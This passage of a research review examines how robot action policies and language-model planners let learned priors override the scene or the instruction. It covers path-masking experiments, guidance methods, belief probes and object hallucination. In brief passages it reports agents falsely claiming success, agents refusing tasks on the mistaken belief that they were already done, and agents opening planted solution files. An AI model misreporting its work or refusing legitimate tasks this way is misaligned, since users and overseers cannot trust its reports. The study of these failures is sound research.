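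Blocking the route through the image cut reaches from 29 to 0, so π0.5 could locate the moved object and was already using its location to guide the arm in some trials. Blocking the direct route from the instruction more than doubled the number of reaches, so that route had been suppressing them. With both routes blocked there were only 4 reaches, so most of the extra reaches depended on visual grounding. These results are strong evidence of an override, because visual grounding was present and in use but the direct effect of the instruction usually outweighed it.

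General damage to the network might explain the fall to 0, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 15 to 81 completed tasks. In a further run with the image route blocked and the objects in their original places, π0.5 still reached the requested object in 213 of 250 trials.

The researchers also gave the two routes different instructions and found that the direct route, in which the action tokens attend to the instruction, can carry a remembered place. In trials with a moved can of alphabet soup, the gripper closed at the soup's old place 29 times out of 50 when the action tokens attended to the soup instruction. It did so 9 times when they attended to another object's instruction or to none. In trials with orange juice, the gripper closed at a second object's training place in 16 of 50 trials when the action tokens attended to that object's instruction. It never went there when they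 attended to the orange-juice instruction or to none.

Attention weights would not have revealed this. Blocking the direct route doubled reaches but barely changed the action tokens' attention to the moved object, which was 1.04 times its previous value.

The direct route is only one source of error. When both routes were blocked, so that the instruction could not influence the arm, the gripper still closed at the object's old position in 86 trials and at the other position familiar from training in 74. The scene alone is therefore enough to send the arm to a familiar position, and this policy has both shortcuts.

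### Why π0 differs and familiar scenes hide the conflict

In π0, blocking the direct route never made the policy reach for the moved object. Its name attention was only 0.79 times the image average, so there was little grounding for the block to reveal. Both π0 and π0.5 started from the same VLM, PaliGemma, whose name attention does follow moved objects. Before LIBERO fine-tuning, π0.5 still had this ability but π0 had already lost it, so the difference arose during general robot training.

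A second measurement is consistent with this. When the researchers replaced one object's name with another's, the image tokens covering the two objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the rest of the image in π0.5, but only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much in π0.

The table also suggests that π0's shortcut takes a different route. Blocking the direct route left 198 grasps at the training place, while blocking the route through the image left 126, about the same as blocking both. Nearly all of the instruction's influence in π0 therefore seems to pass through the image tokens, and it leads to the training place. The term "grounding pathway" describes how π0.5 learned to use this connection, which π0 uses mostly for recall.

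Results also vary by object within π0.5. The name "BBQ sauce" did not draw the model's attention specifically to the BBQ sauce, and strengthening the image route did not help the arm reach it. For that object, poor grounding explains the failure better than an override does.

These effects do not appear in the original scenes, where π0.5 reached the requested object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. In those scenes, locating an object and recalling its usual place lead to the same spot, so training on them does little to favor one over the other. The masking results come from two policies and five simulated tasks with one type of arm, so the balance between the routes may well differ in other settings.

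### The claim that vision dominates language

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In an earlier version of the study, Grant and colleagues reported more than 25,000 rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, using π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. They wrote that "vision completely dominates language". Policies succeeded about as often with an empty prompt as with the correct one, although a classifier could use their internal states to tell the prompts apart with 99.3 percent accuracy.

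The current version, which covers six models and more than 420,000 rollouts, does not support such a strong claim. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 percent on LIBERO's Goal suite, from 91.0 to 31.6 percent on Object, and from 91.0 to 55.0 percent on Spatial. Grant and colleagues now conclude that language is necessary only when the scene leaves the task ambiguous.

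The effect of removing instructions also depends on the model. On the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT kept a 96 percent success rate without instructions, but SmolVLA's fell from 89.2 percent to zero.

The researchers also tried to isolate the influence of vision by recording the internal states of π0.5's VLM during a normal run and inserting them into a run with no instruction. Success on Goal rose from 6 to 80 percent, which they attribute to visual context. But the network had computed those states with the correct instruction present, and the masking experiment shows that π0.5's image tokens absorb information from the instruction. The recovery may therefore be due to language information already in those states.

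In a third experiment, Grant and colleagues inserted states from one task while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then followed the first task's movement 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent for SmolVLA. They conclude that policies replay motor programs tied to fixed coordinates.

For π0.5, however, they overwrote every action token in two of the last layers of an 18-layer action expert at every time step. Hardly any computation remains after those layers, so the network was bound to output something close to the recorded movement. The result shows that those layers contain a nearly finished movement, but it gives little evidence about how an unaltered policy chooses one.

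Tests on a real UR10e arm have the same limitation. After the researchers moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres, the policy with inserted states sent the arm to the recorded position in all 50 trials. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy was using its camera. This fits the earlier finding that π0.5 follows small shifts.

Another of their results agrees better with the masking experiment. In four of five architectures, editing the VLM's state at the instruction positions restored the policy's choice of goal when it was given no instruction, while random edits did not. Language information can therefore control these policies. The claim that vision dominates fits many familiar scenes, where the image and the instruction indicate the same task, but it does not predict what the policies do when the two conflict.

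### Attribution by hiding parts of the image

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measure which parts of an image affect the action. They blur random sets of patches, run the policy again and record how far the predicted action a_k moves from the original action a. Each patch then gets an Interventional Significance Score:

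ISS_i = average of ‖a_k − a‖² over the runs k in which patch i was blurred

They use these scores to compute a Nuisance Mass Ratio, which is the share of the highest-scoring patches that lie in irrelevant areas such as the background or unrelated objects. The highest-scoring patches are those that together make up the top 10 percent of the total score.

They fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated tasks and tested it on 41, of which 23 were new to it. Across tasks and random seeds, the ratio correlated with success at −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more where irrelevant areas affected its actions more. They tried five cut-offs for the top patches and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. New tasks may raise the ratio and lower success independently, so the correlation doesn't establish that irrelevant details caused the failures.

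The paper also compares ISS with attention by altering irrelevant areas and checking how closely changes in each map tracked changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This favours intervention over attention, but ISS has a built-in advantage because its scores are changes in the action.

A low ratio would not rule out an instruction shortcut, because the method counts the robot's own arm as relevant. A policy that used its arm's position to steer towards a remembered place could have a ratio near zero. Masking the routes instead tests whether the instruction leads the arm to the object or to its former place. ISS is also slow, taking about 5.2 seconds per measurement compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend it for analysis after the fact.

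### Counterfactual Action Guidance

If a familiar scene pulls the arm towards its usual task, one remedy is to strengthen the instruction while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which combines an action predicted with the instruction and one predicted without it:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets estimates how much the instruction changes the action. Setting ω to 1 gives the original policy, and a larger value amplifies the change. Suppose the requested object stands 20 centimetres to the right of the usual one. Without an instruction, the arm heads for the usual object. With the instruction and ω at 1, it heads for a point 12 centimetres to the right of that object. Raising ω to 1.5 would move the point to 18 centimetres, and raising it to 3 would overshoot to 36. Fang and colleagues found that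 too much guidance made manipulation less accurate. They chose 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more heavily on the scene.

The training-free version of CAG gets a_uncond by running the same policy without the instruction. The other version trains a separate policy on images and actions only. This avoids giving a policy an empty instruction when it was never trained with one, but requires a second network.

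In simulation, when the request differed from the scene's usual task, the training-free version of CAG raised π0.5's success from 13.2 to 16.8 percent, and the version with a second network raised it to 21.7 percent. The rate at which π0.5 completed the usual task instead of the requested one fell from 60.9 percent to 43.5 and 36.2 percent, respectively. CAG therefore reduced completions of the wrong task much more than it increased completions of the correct one. Even with the second network, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4 to 2.1 percent, probably because the instruction barely changed its actions to begin with.

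On a real Franka arm, CAG with a second network raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the arm went for the right target by 9.4 points. Gains were largest when the arm had to put the same cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it as usual, with success rising from 4 to 13 of 20 trials. When told to take the left of three identical cups, the arm still took the usual middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

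CAG also helped when combined with extra demonstrations. On four alternative tasks, it raised π0.5's successes from 8 to 20 of 40 with one demonstration per task, and from 22 to 30 with two. Adding CAG to one demonstration therefore helped about as much on these tasks as adding a second demonstration.

The training-free version increased the time per prediction from 80 to 127 milliseconds without using more memory. The second network brought it to 133 milliseconds and increased memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes.

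### When a stronger instruction makes the error worse

CAG assumes that the instruction pulls the arm in the correct direction. The masking experiment shows that in π0.5, after an object has moved, the same instruction can pull the arm towards both the object's new place and its old one. Suppose the butter has moved from left to right, and the instruction's effect is +1 (rightward) through the image and −3 (leftward) through the direct route. If the two effects simply add up, the total is −2. CAG with ω at 1.5 multiplies this by 1.5, to −3, which pushes the arm further towards the place on the left, where there is now nothing or the wrong object.

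Zhang, Li and colleagues found that when the alphabet soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without CAG but in only 5 with it. Most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. CAG helped with the orange juice, so its effect depends on which route is stronger for a given object.

### Pathway-Separated Guidance

The same team's remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), adjusts the two routes independently. At each of the ten steps in π0.5's action expert, the network predicts a velocity v, which sets the size and direction of the next change to the movement. PSG computes this velocity again with each route masked:

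v_g = v − v[main-camera image tokens cannot attend to object names]

v_d = v − v[action tokens cannot attend to the instruction]

The first difference is the effect of grounding, and the second is the direct effect of the instruction. PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies grounding and subtracts the whole direct effect. In the butter example, PSG would add 5 × 1 + 3 = 8 to the velocity, towards the butter's new position. PSG doesn't change when the gripper opens and closes, and it needs no further training or outside information about the object's location.

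Zhang, Li and colleagues compared PSG with the training-free version of CAG. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, Goal suite | 33.2 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, Spatial suite | 45.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| Different task requested | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
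| Layout changes in LIBERO-Plus | 85.8 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG has the clearest advantage when objects have moved. On LIBERO-CF, where the layout stays the same and only the request changes, the two methods are about equal. Strengthening the instruction is a reasonable remedy when the main problem is that the policy defaults to the scene's usual task, but not when the instruction itself leads the policy to the wrong place.

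The methods also differ in how much they reduce success on ordinary tasks. On the original LIBERO tasks, PSG lowered success by 1.5 points and CAG lowered it by 9, mostly because CAG's success on the Long suite fell from 92.4 to 73.0 percent. CAG preserved performance on familiar tasks in Fang and colleagues' real-robot trials, but they used the version of CAG with a second network.

Some of the episodes in the main comparison were also used to choose a and b. In episodes that shared no task or starting state with the ones used for that choice, PSG raised success on moved objects from 13.9 to 28.2 percent. This 14-point gain is smaller than the 24-point gain in the table and is probably a better guide to performance on new tasks. The exact value of a matters little, since values from 1 to 8 gave similar numbers of reaches.

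Both parts of the formula contribute. In a separate set of 200 trials, π0.5 completed 33 tasks. Amplifying grounding alone raised this to 52, removing the direct effect alone raised it to 58, and doing both raised it to 84.

For each prediction, PSG requires one extra pass through the images and instruction, plus two extra passes through the action expert at each of the ten steps. A prediction took about 0.25 seconds with PSG, 0.24 with CAG, and 0.15 to 0.17 with the original policy on the same hardware.

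PSG cannot supply grounding that a policy lacks. With PSG, the policy never reached the moved BBQ sauce in the main comparison, and PSG raised π0's reaches only from 0 to 6 of 500, with no completed tasks. Distance also remains a problem. For objects moved more than 30 centimetres, PSG raised π0.5's reaches from 24 to 50 percent but its success only from 6 to 13 percent. When the researchers replaced the grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position, reaches rose to 81 percent but success only to 18 percent, so choosing the right destination is evidently only part of the difficulty at that distance.

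All of PSG's results come from simulation. The method also depends on which tokens in a network can attend to which. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, where the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, both grounding and recall would have to pass through the text tokens, so PSG's masks could not separate grounding from recall.

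## Language-model planners that discount feedback from the environment

In some robots, a language model plans and other software moves the arm. The model picks a high-level step such as "open drawer 2", the environment returns a text description or an image of the result, and the model picks the next step. Unlike most VLAs, a planner usually rereads a record of its earlier steps and written reasoning, so a mistaken belief can persist after an observation contradicts it and influence many later steps.

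### Probing beliefs before and after feedback

Wang and colleagues measured belief inertia in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They appended a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the logits of the two answers:

s(h, q) = logit(yes | h, q) − logit(no | h, q)

Some questions invite a "yes" or a "no" whatever the history h contains, so they subtracted the score for an empty history. They then multiplied by y, which is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no":

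A = y · [s(h, q) − s(∅, q)]

A positive A means the belief is correct. As a check, the researchers compared the probe's answers with the agents' next written thoughts in 100 cases. The answers matched 96 percent of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92 percent of those that implied "yes".

They then collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored new feedback. A was close to zero before the agent's latest action and became strongly negative once the history included the action but not its result. Adding the feedback raised A slightly, but it stayed negative. The agents had therefore kept a wrong expectation that they had just formed about the action's result, rather than a long-held belief.

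The researchers took cases where an agent had ignored feedback and cut the history to the last two turns. The agents still ignored the feedback in 95 percent of these cases, so a long, crowded history is not the main cause. Because the sample included only cases where agents had already ignored feedback, the 95 percent is not a general error rate.

Adding a correct description of the environment to the history made A positive and raised the success rate considerably. The agents could evidently act correctly once they had the right belief, although the description may also have given them facts that were missing from the feedback they ignored.

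### A search for a knife

The earlier example of the overlooked knife, with invented scores, shows how the measurement works. The agent has just found a drawer empty, and the probe question is "Is there a knife on the coffee table?" With an empty history, the model's score for this question is −1.0. A knife is there, so y is +1.

| Stage | Latest entry in the history | s | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The drawer is empty | −1.2 | −0.2 |
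| After the action | Go to the coffee table | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| After the feedback | On the table are a knife and a newspaper | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The simulator's text is accurate, so the list should have been enough for the agent to conclude that it no longer needed to find a knife. Instead, the agent goes to search the countertop, which wastes a step. Its history now also contains the false statement that it still needs to find a knife, and it will reread that statement at the next step.

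Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), has the agent write an estimate, a verification and an update before it acts. In this episode, the agent would first estimate that the table holds no knife. It would then check the feedback and write that this contradicts the estimate, because the feedback lists a knife. Next, it would update its belief to state that a knife is on the coffee table and that its hands are empty. It would then pick up the knife. At the next step, the agent would receive this short belief statement instead of the full history.

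In the paper's formula, the model already has the feedback when it writes the estimate, although the paper presents the estimate as a prediction made before the agent processes the feedback. The published prompt also has the model write the expectation and the comparison together. The method therefore enforces an explicit comparison but not a true prediction.

### What Estimate-Verify-Update changed

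Wang and colleagues tested EVU on ALFWorld, on VirtualHome, another simulated household, and on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. These are some of the success rates on unfamiliar tasks, in percent, without and with EVU:

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
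| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GRPO | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The small trained models gained much more than DeepSeek, whose improvements amount to about three, one and five extra tasks.

Part of the gain probably comes from the shorter history. MEM1, a method that compresses the history but has no estimate or verification step, scored 64.9 percent on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. If MEM1 used the same GRPO-trained model, as the matching EVU figure suggests, compression alone accounts for about 12 of the 18 points gained. The gain is less likely to come from extra reasoning text. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek wrote more when told to reflect several times than it did with EVU, but it scored lower, at 46.3 percent.

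### Plans that use absent objects

Planners can also contradict the scene before they take a first step. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave language models a text list of the objects in a scene and a household task, and asked for the goals in a formal notation. Because the scene was already in words, poor eyesight could not explain the errors. The researchers then removed either one object that the task needed or all of them. In VirtualHome scenes, the plans mentioned this share of the missing objects:

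| Model | One needed object removed (%) | All needed objects removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 47.6 | 70.7 |

Not all of these mentions come from a learned expectation about the scene, because the task often names the missing object. When a model was told to put "the books" into a carton but there were no books, it listed two with invented identification numbers, possibly just because the instruction mentioned them. A laundry task is better evidence of a prior. When the researchers removed both the washing machine and the soap, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to how often the objects occur together in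 training text.

In another test, they added a phrase to the instruction that mentioned an object that was not in the scene, such as "Be sure not to bump into the printer". They counted a plan as a hallucination if it included not touching the printer, even though this would have done no harm.

The researchers also gave three of the smaller models feedback on their first plans. Feedback that named the invented objects worked much better than general guidance. With all needed objects missing, Llama-3-8B's rate was 66.5 percent without feedback, 59.1 percent with general guidance and 25.4 percent with the objects named. The corresponding rates for Qwen-14B were 70.7, 55.4 and 42.4 percent, so it still used many objects after being told that they did not exist.

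A plan can be wrong even when it includes only objects that are present. When one model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have one, it turned on the shower.

Planners also depend on details that an instruction could leave out. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened instructions such as "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread", and success fell by about a fifth on average across six agents.

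### Instructions with a false premise

Robot policies often carry out their usual task when the instruction does not fit the scene, and planners have a similar weakness. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether VLMs acting as robot planners decline instructions they should not carry out. Their benchmark pairs 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image in a fixed format, and rules and templates turned the descriptions into instructions. A second model judged whether each planner had acted or abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 97.5 percent of a 200-item sample.

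In the false-premise category, the scene already has the state that the instruction asks for, as in "turn off the monitor" when the monitor is off. In the missing-object category, the requested object is not in the image. The rates of abstention, in percent, were:

| Model | False premise | Missing object | Contradictory instruction | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 75.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 |
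| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.5 | 47.7 | 28.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7.6 | 23.2 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 59.4 | 26.5 | 26.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 7.0 | 31.7 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 29.0 | 12.9 |

Every model abstained far less often on false premises than on missing objects. The overall rate also covers vague requests such as "move that over there", which are not overrides because no observation contradicts an expectation. Some of the missing-object failures are debatable, because a robot that can move might sensibly look for a mug that is not in the picture. The analysis of GPT-5.4's errors includes 287 replies that proposed searching before acting.

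### Compliance and failure to see

When a planner tries to switch off a monitor that is already off, it may have misjudged the monitor's state, or it may have judged the state correctly and followed the instruction anyway. Several results suggest that the second cause is common.

The contradictory instructions, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it", can be identified from their wording alone. Even the best model abstained on only 36.3 percent of them, so poor perception cannot explain all the failures.

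Changing the prompt affected abstention much more than changing the model did. The original prompt told the model to say what it would do to complete the task and did not mention declining. When Yeke and colleagues added a list of reasons to abstain, abstention on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 90.8 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. A prompt cannot improve a model's vision, but it can direct the model's attention to details it would otherwise not check.

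However, the model should decline every instruction in the benchmark, so one that declined everything would score 100 percent. The added list also closely matched the benchmark's categories. Without a comparison on ordinary, feasible instructions, the gain could reflect general caution as well as better judgement. Asking the same model whether the monitor is on before giving it the instruction would show more directly whether it misperceived the scene or complied despite perceiving it correctly.

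More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini abstain more often. As its reasoning effort rose from none to high, its abstention rate fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percent on missing objects and stayed near 3 percent on false premises. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer deliberation helps a model construct workarounds. In *HEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash used more absent objects with thinking on, which fits this explanation.

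In software tasks, reasoning had the opposite effect. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed files containing complete solutions where agents would find them. In one benchmark, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran 17.7 percent of the solutions it found with low reasoning effort and 45.7 percent with high effort. Agents may also ignore a file labelled as the solution to avoid cheating, so this is weaker evidence of discounted feedback than the knife example.

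### Searching where objects usually are

When a robot searches an unfamiliar building, a prior is often the best information it has. The 2023 paper *Navigation with Large Language Models* describes a robot that had to find an oven in an apartment it had never entered. The language model directed the robot towards cabinets and a microwave instead of a bedroom door, and the robot found the oven. In an office, the same method led a robot to a sink despite errors in object detection.

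Language models predict which room an object is in better than they predict its position within the room. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had two open models generate room layouts and used them to guide simulated searches of real rooms. Compared with a search that treated all positions as equally likely, using Qwen3.5-27B's layouts reduced the area searched by 3.6 to 7.7 percent of the room's area. That was only 14 to 32 percent of the reduction achieved with a prior built from real layouts. *O-STaR* (2026) also notes that language models capture the habits of a population but not those of a particular home.

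A prior becomes harmful when a failed search does not weaken it. Suppose a robot gives the kitchen a 60 percent chance of containing a mug and two other rooms 20 percent each. It searches the kitchen thoroughly enough to find a mug there nine times out of ten, and finds nothing. The kitchen's probability should fall to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13

and each of the other rooms should rise to about 0.43. A robot that ranks rooms only by how well they go with mugs would return to the kitchen. *OmniNav* (2026) reports this behaviour in an ablation. When its developers removed the part of the system that tracks search progress, the agent revisited plausible regions that it had already explored. The ablation changed the search method, not the layout, so it does not measure how often agents fail in unusual homes.

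*IGV-RRT* (2026) comes closer to that case by moving objects after the robot has mapped their likely locations. The old map can then mislead the robot, and the system corrects for this by accumulating camera evidence during the search. If the objects have not moved, the old map alone can be enough.

Agarwal, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Where to Look*, combine a VLM's guesses with the robot's direct observations by adding log-odds. The VLM estimates the probability p that an object, such as a cupboard, contains or hides the target, and each new viewpoint adds log(p / (1 − p)) to the running total. The researchers limit p to between 0.001 and 0.999, so one estimate can add at most 6.91. Space that the robot has observed to be empty gets −6.91. A single confident guess can therefore at most cancel a direct observation, but two could outweigh it. As a further safeguard, the system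 chooses actions by how much promising, unobserved space they would reveal. On a real humanoid robot, it outperformed both a search based on geometry alone and planning by a language model.

### Why agents replan after some failures

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, report more favourable results. They connected four large language models to a simulated household robot through software tools for looking, moving, grasping and placing. When a grasp or placement failed, the models tended to make a new plan without being told to. For example, many tried to put a television on the shelf, received a failure message, and still put away the three intended objects.

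The researchers report this qualitatively, without a rate, and add that recovery sometimes took several failed attempts. Each of the four models succeeded at putting objects on a shelf in 80 to 100 percent of runs. When the task was to swap two objects, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4 percent of runs, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2 percent, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet in all 16 runs.

The same agents were often wrong about whether they had finished. DeepSeek reported success in every run, including the roughly 75 swaps it failed. Some models refused to start a task on the mistaken grounds that they had already completed it.

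The form of the feedback could explain much of this contrast. When a placement fails in Shaji and colleagues' system, the agent receives a message stating which condition it violated (for example, the location was occupied), so it has little to infer. In the knife example, the agent's move to the table succeeded, and the important fact was one item in a list. The agent had to connect that item to its goal with no signal that anything was wrong. A false belief about whether a task is finished is similar, because the tool for ending a task records the agent's verdict without correcting it.

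Other environments give less informative feedback. ALFWorld responds to an invalid action with "Nothing happened" and no reason. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a household environment where an agent can carry only one object and an attempt to take a second fails silently. Agents that had not explored the environment beforehand kept repeating failed actions. When feedback is visual, the agent must also infer from the image that an action has failed. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), agents given images collided repeatedly, especially in corners, and did not adjust their movements.

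Model size is a competing explanation. Shaji and colleagues used very large models and found that models of around 24 billion parameters could not link the steps, whereas Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The feedback experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing general and specific feedback within the same model. Feedback that named the invented objects worked better than general feedback for all three models when an instruction mentioned an absent object or when one needed object was missing, so the form of the feedback matters even at a fixed model size.

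## Training methods that make a policy use its inputs

Guidance methods such as CAG and PSG correct a policy while it runs. Training methods try to prevent overrides earlier, by changing the demonstrations, the loss, the network structure or the training inputs. Researchers report higher benchmark scores for nearly all of these methods. But a policy can score higher on familiar scenes just by grasping more reliably, so higher scores are weak evidence that it has started to use an input it used to ignore. A counterfactual scene test of policies trained with and without the method is much better evidence.

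### Demonstrations that require both image and instruction

Suppose a robot is trained to pick up a mug, a bowl, a can or a box from a table with four places. If every demonstration uses the same layout, the robot needs the instruction to know which object to pick up, but it does not need to locate the object, because each one is always in the same place. Engineers can remove this shortcut by rotating the objects through four layouts, so that each object stands in each place once, and recording all four instructions in every layout. Across these 16 cases, a robot that uses only the starting image or only the instruction picks the right place one time in four. A large network could still memorise all 16 cases, but engineers can test for this with the other 20 of the 24 possible layouts.

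Simulators make such data easy to produce. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 pick-and-place demonstrations across 500 scenes, with random objects and layouts. They trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame. Its remaining uncertainty about the instruction was 0.072, compared with about 0.000000002 for LIBERO's Object suite. Even 0.072 is less than 2 percent of the uncertainty for 75 equally likely instructions, presumably because the arm is already heading for one of the objects in most frames.

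After training on these demonstrations, π0 still succeeded in only 26 percent of trials with familiar objects in new layouts, and it often took the wrong object. π0.5 succeeded in 48 percent, and its main problem was misaligned grasps.

A cheaper option is to write new instructions for existing recordings. Glossop and colleagues developed a method that generates such counterfactual instructions, but *CounterAlign* (2026) states that this method requires costly relabelling by a large model and inherits the weaknesses of VLMs in spatial and physical reasoning.

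In driving, engineers cannot safely stage every mistake a model might make. *Counterfactual VLA*, which Nvidia researchers presented at CVPR 2026, gets corrective examples from the model's own plans. The researchers run a base version of the model, select scenes where its plans could be better, and label them with reasoning that leads from the flawed plan to an improved one. After training on these examples, the model writes out its intended manoeuvres, reasons about their consequences in the current scene, and revises them if necessary before generating a path.

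The counterfactuals here are alternative plans for the same scene, so better paths on recorded drives don't show that the model would react to a vehicle added to the image. The method also works only if the written revision affects the path. When researchers rewrote the reasons given by several driving VLAs, the changes had only a weak effect on the paths.

### Separating a vision-only prior from the effect of language

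More data may not be enough to make a policy follow instructions. *CounterAlign* argues that imitation learning gives the policy the instruction as an input but never requires its actions to match what the instruction means. Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, adds a loss term meant to impose that requirement.

They give the VLM 64 trainable tokens, called latent action queries, and pass only the internal states of these tokens to the action head. In this VLM, a token can attend only to the tokens before it. If the order is image, instruction, queries, the queries combine both inputs and the action head learns the ordinary policy p(a | v, l). If the order is image, queries, instruction, the queries draw on the image alone and the action head learns the prior p(a | v). The loss is

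L = (1 − λ) L_policy + λ L_prior − β L_LLR

L_LLR = log p(l | v, q) − log p(l | v)

L_policy and L_prior are the action errors for the two orders, and q is the state of the queries in the image-only order. Lian and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and β to 0.1. They intend L_LLR to reward actions that make the instruction easier to guess. After training, the robot runs only the order with the instruction before the queries, so the method adds no delay.

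The implementation does not match this intention. In the image-only order, q contains only information from the image, so for an ideal predictor p(l | v, q) equals p(l | v) and L_LLR is zero for every action. The term helped in practice, but the derivation doesn't explain why. On SimplerEnv, the original policy succeeded in 55.2 percent of trials, the version with queries in 57.5 percent, the version with both orders but no L_LLR in 61.3 percent, and the full method in 66.5 percent. Raising β to 0.3 lowered the full method's success rate to 61.6 percent. Training the original policy to predict the instruction from the image gave 56.9 percent.

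Not all of LangForce's gains come from better use of language. In six RoboCasa tasks that end with closing a door or drawer, LangForce raised the ordinary policy's success rate from 50.3 to 55.7 percent, but a policy trained without instructions reached 54.0. In four tasks that start from a placemat, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.0 for the ordinary policy and 48.0 for LangForce. Better use of the instruction is a plausible explanation for the gain in those four tasks.

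Lian and colleagues also measured how well each network could predict the instruction from a LIBERO Goal image. The loss was 8.51 nats per token for the original policy and 9.47 for LangForce, and they interpret the higher loss as healthy uncertainty about the task. But a network that assigned equal probability to the ten possible instructions would have a loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both networks therefore predicted the instruction very poorly, and the higher loss is not evidence that LangForce had the right amount of uncertainty.

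The best test of LangForce used a real Franka arm and four vegetables in one scene, with 100 demonstrations for each vegetable. Because the scene was the same for every request, the robot needed the instruction to choose the right vegetable. Success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. However, the results don't separate wrong choices from failed grasps, and all four requests were in the training data. With a red block, a colour absent from the demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 9 of 30 trials. Neither experiment moved an object away from a location that the policy had learned to associate with its name.

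Xu and colleagues separate the same two terms by training them in sequence. Their system, BayesVLA, first learns to act from images alone. They then freeze most of this network, add attention layers that receive the instruction, and train only those layers and the action head. They use half the demonstrations for each stage, so that the second stage cannot succeed by repeating actions memorised in the first.

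For grasping, a separately trained model called AnyGrasp proposes ways to pick up the objects in view, and the language layers choose among them. After contact, a diffusion network produces the movement. The new layers also receive image features v_i, each weighted by how well it matches the instruction:

v_i′ = s_i · v_i

where s_i is the similarity between that image patch and the whole instruction in CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space.

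In the second stage, the new layers receive image features as well as the instruction, so they can also lower the loss by extracting visual details that the frozen network missed. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that this stage has to use the instruction because the frozen network has already learned what it can from the image alone.

BayesVLA underwent two counterfactual tests in the Object suite of LIBERO-PRO. After position changes, it succeeded in 21 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for π0.5. When the instruction requested a different task, it succeeded in 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for π0.5. After Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions, π0.5 did about as well as BayesVLA on both tests, but the correction might have raised BayesVLA's scores too.

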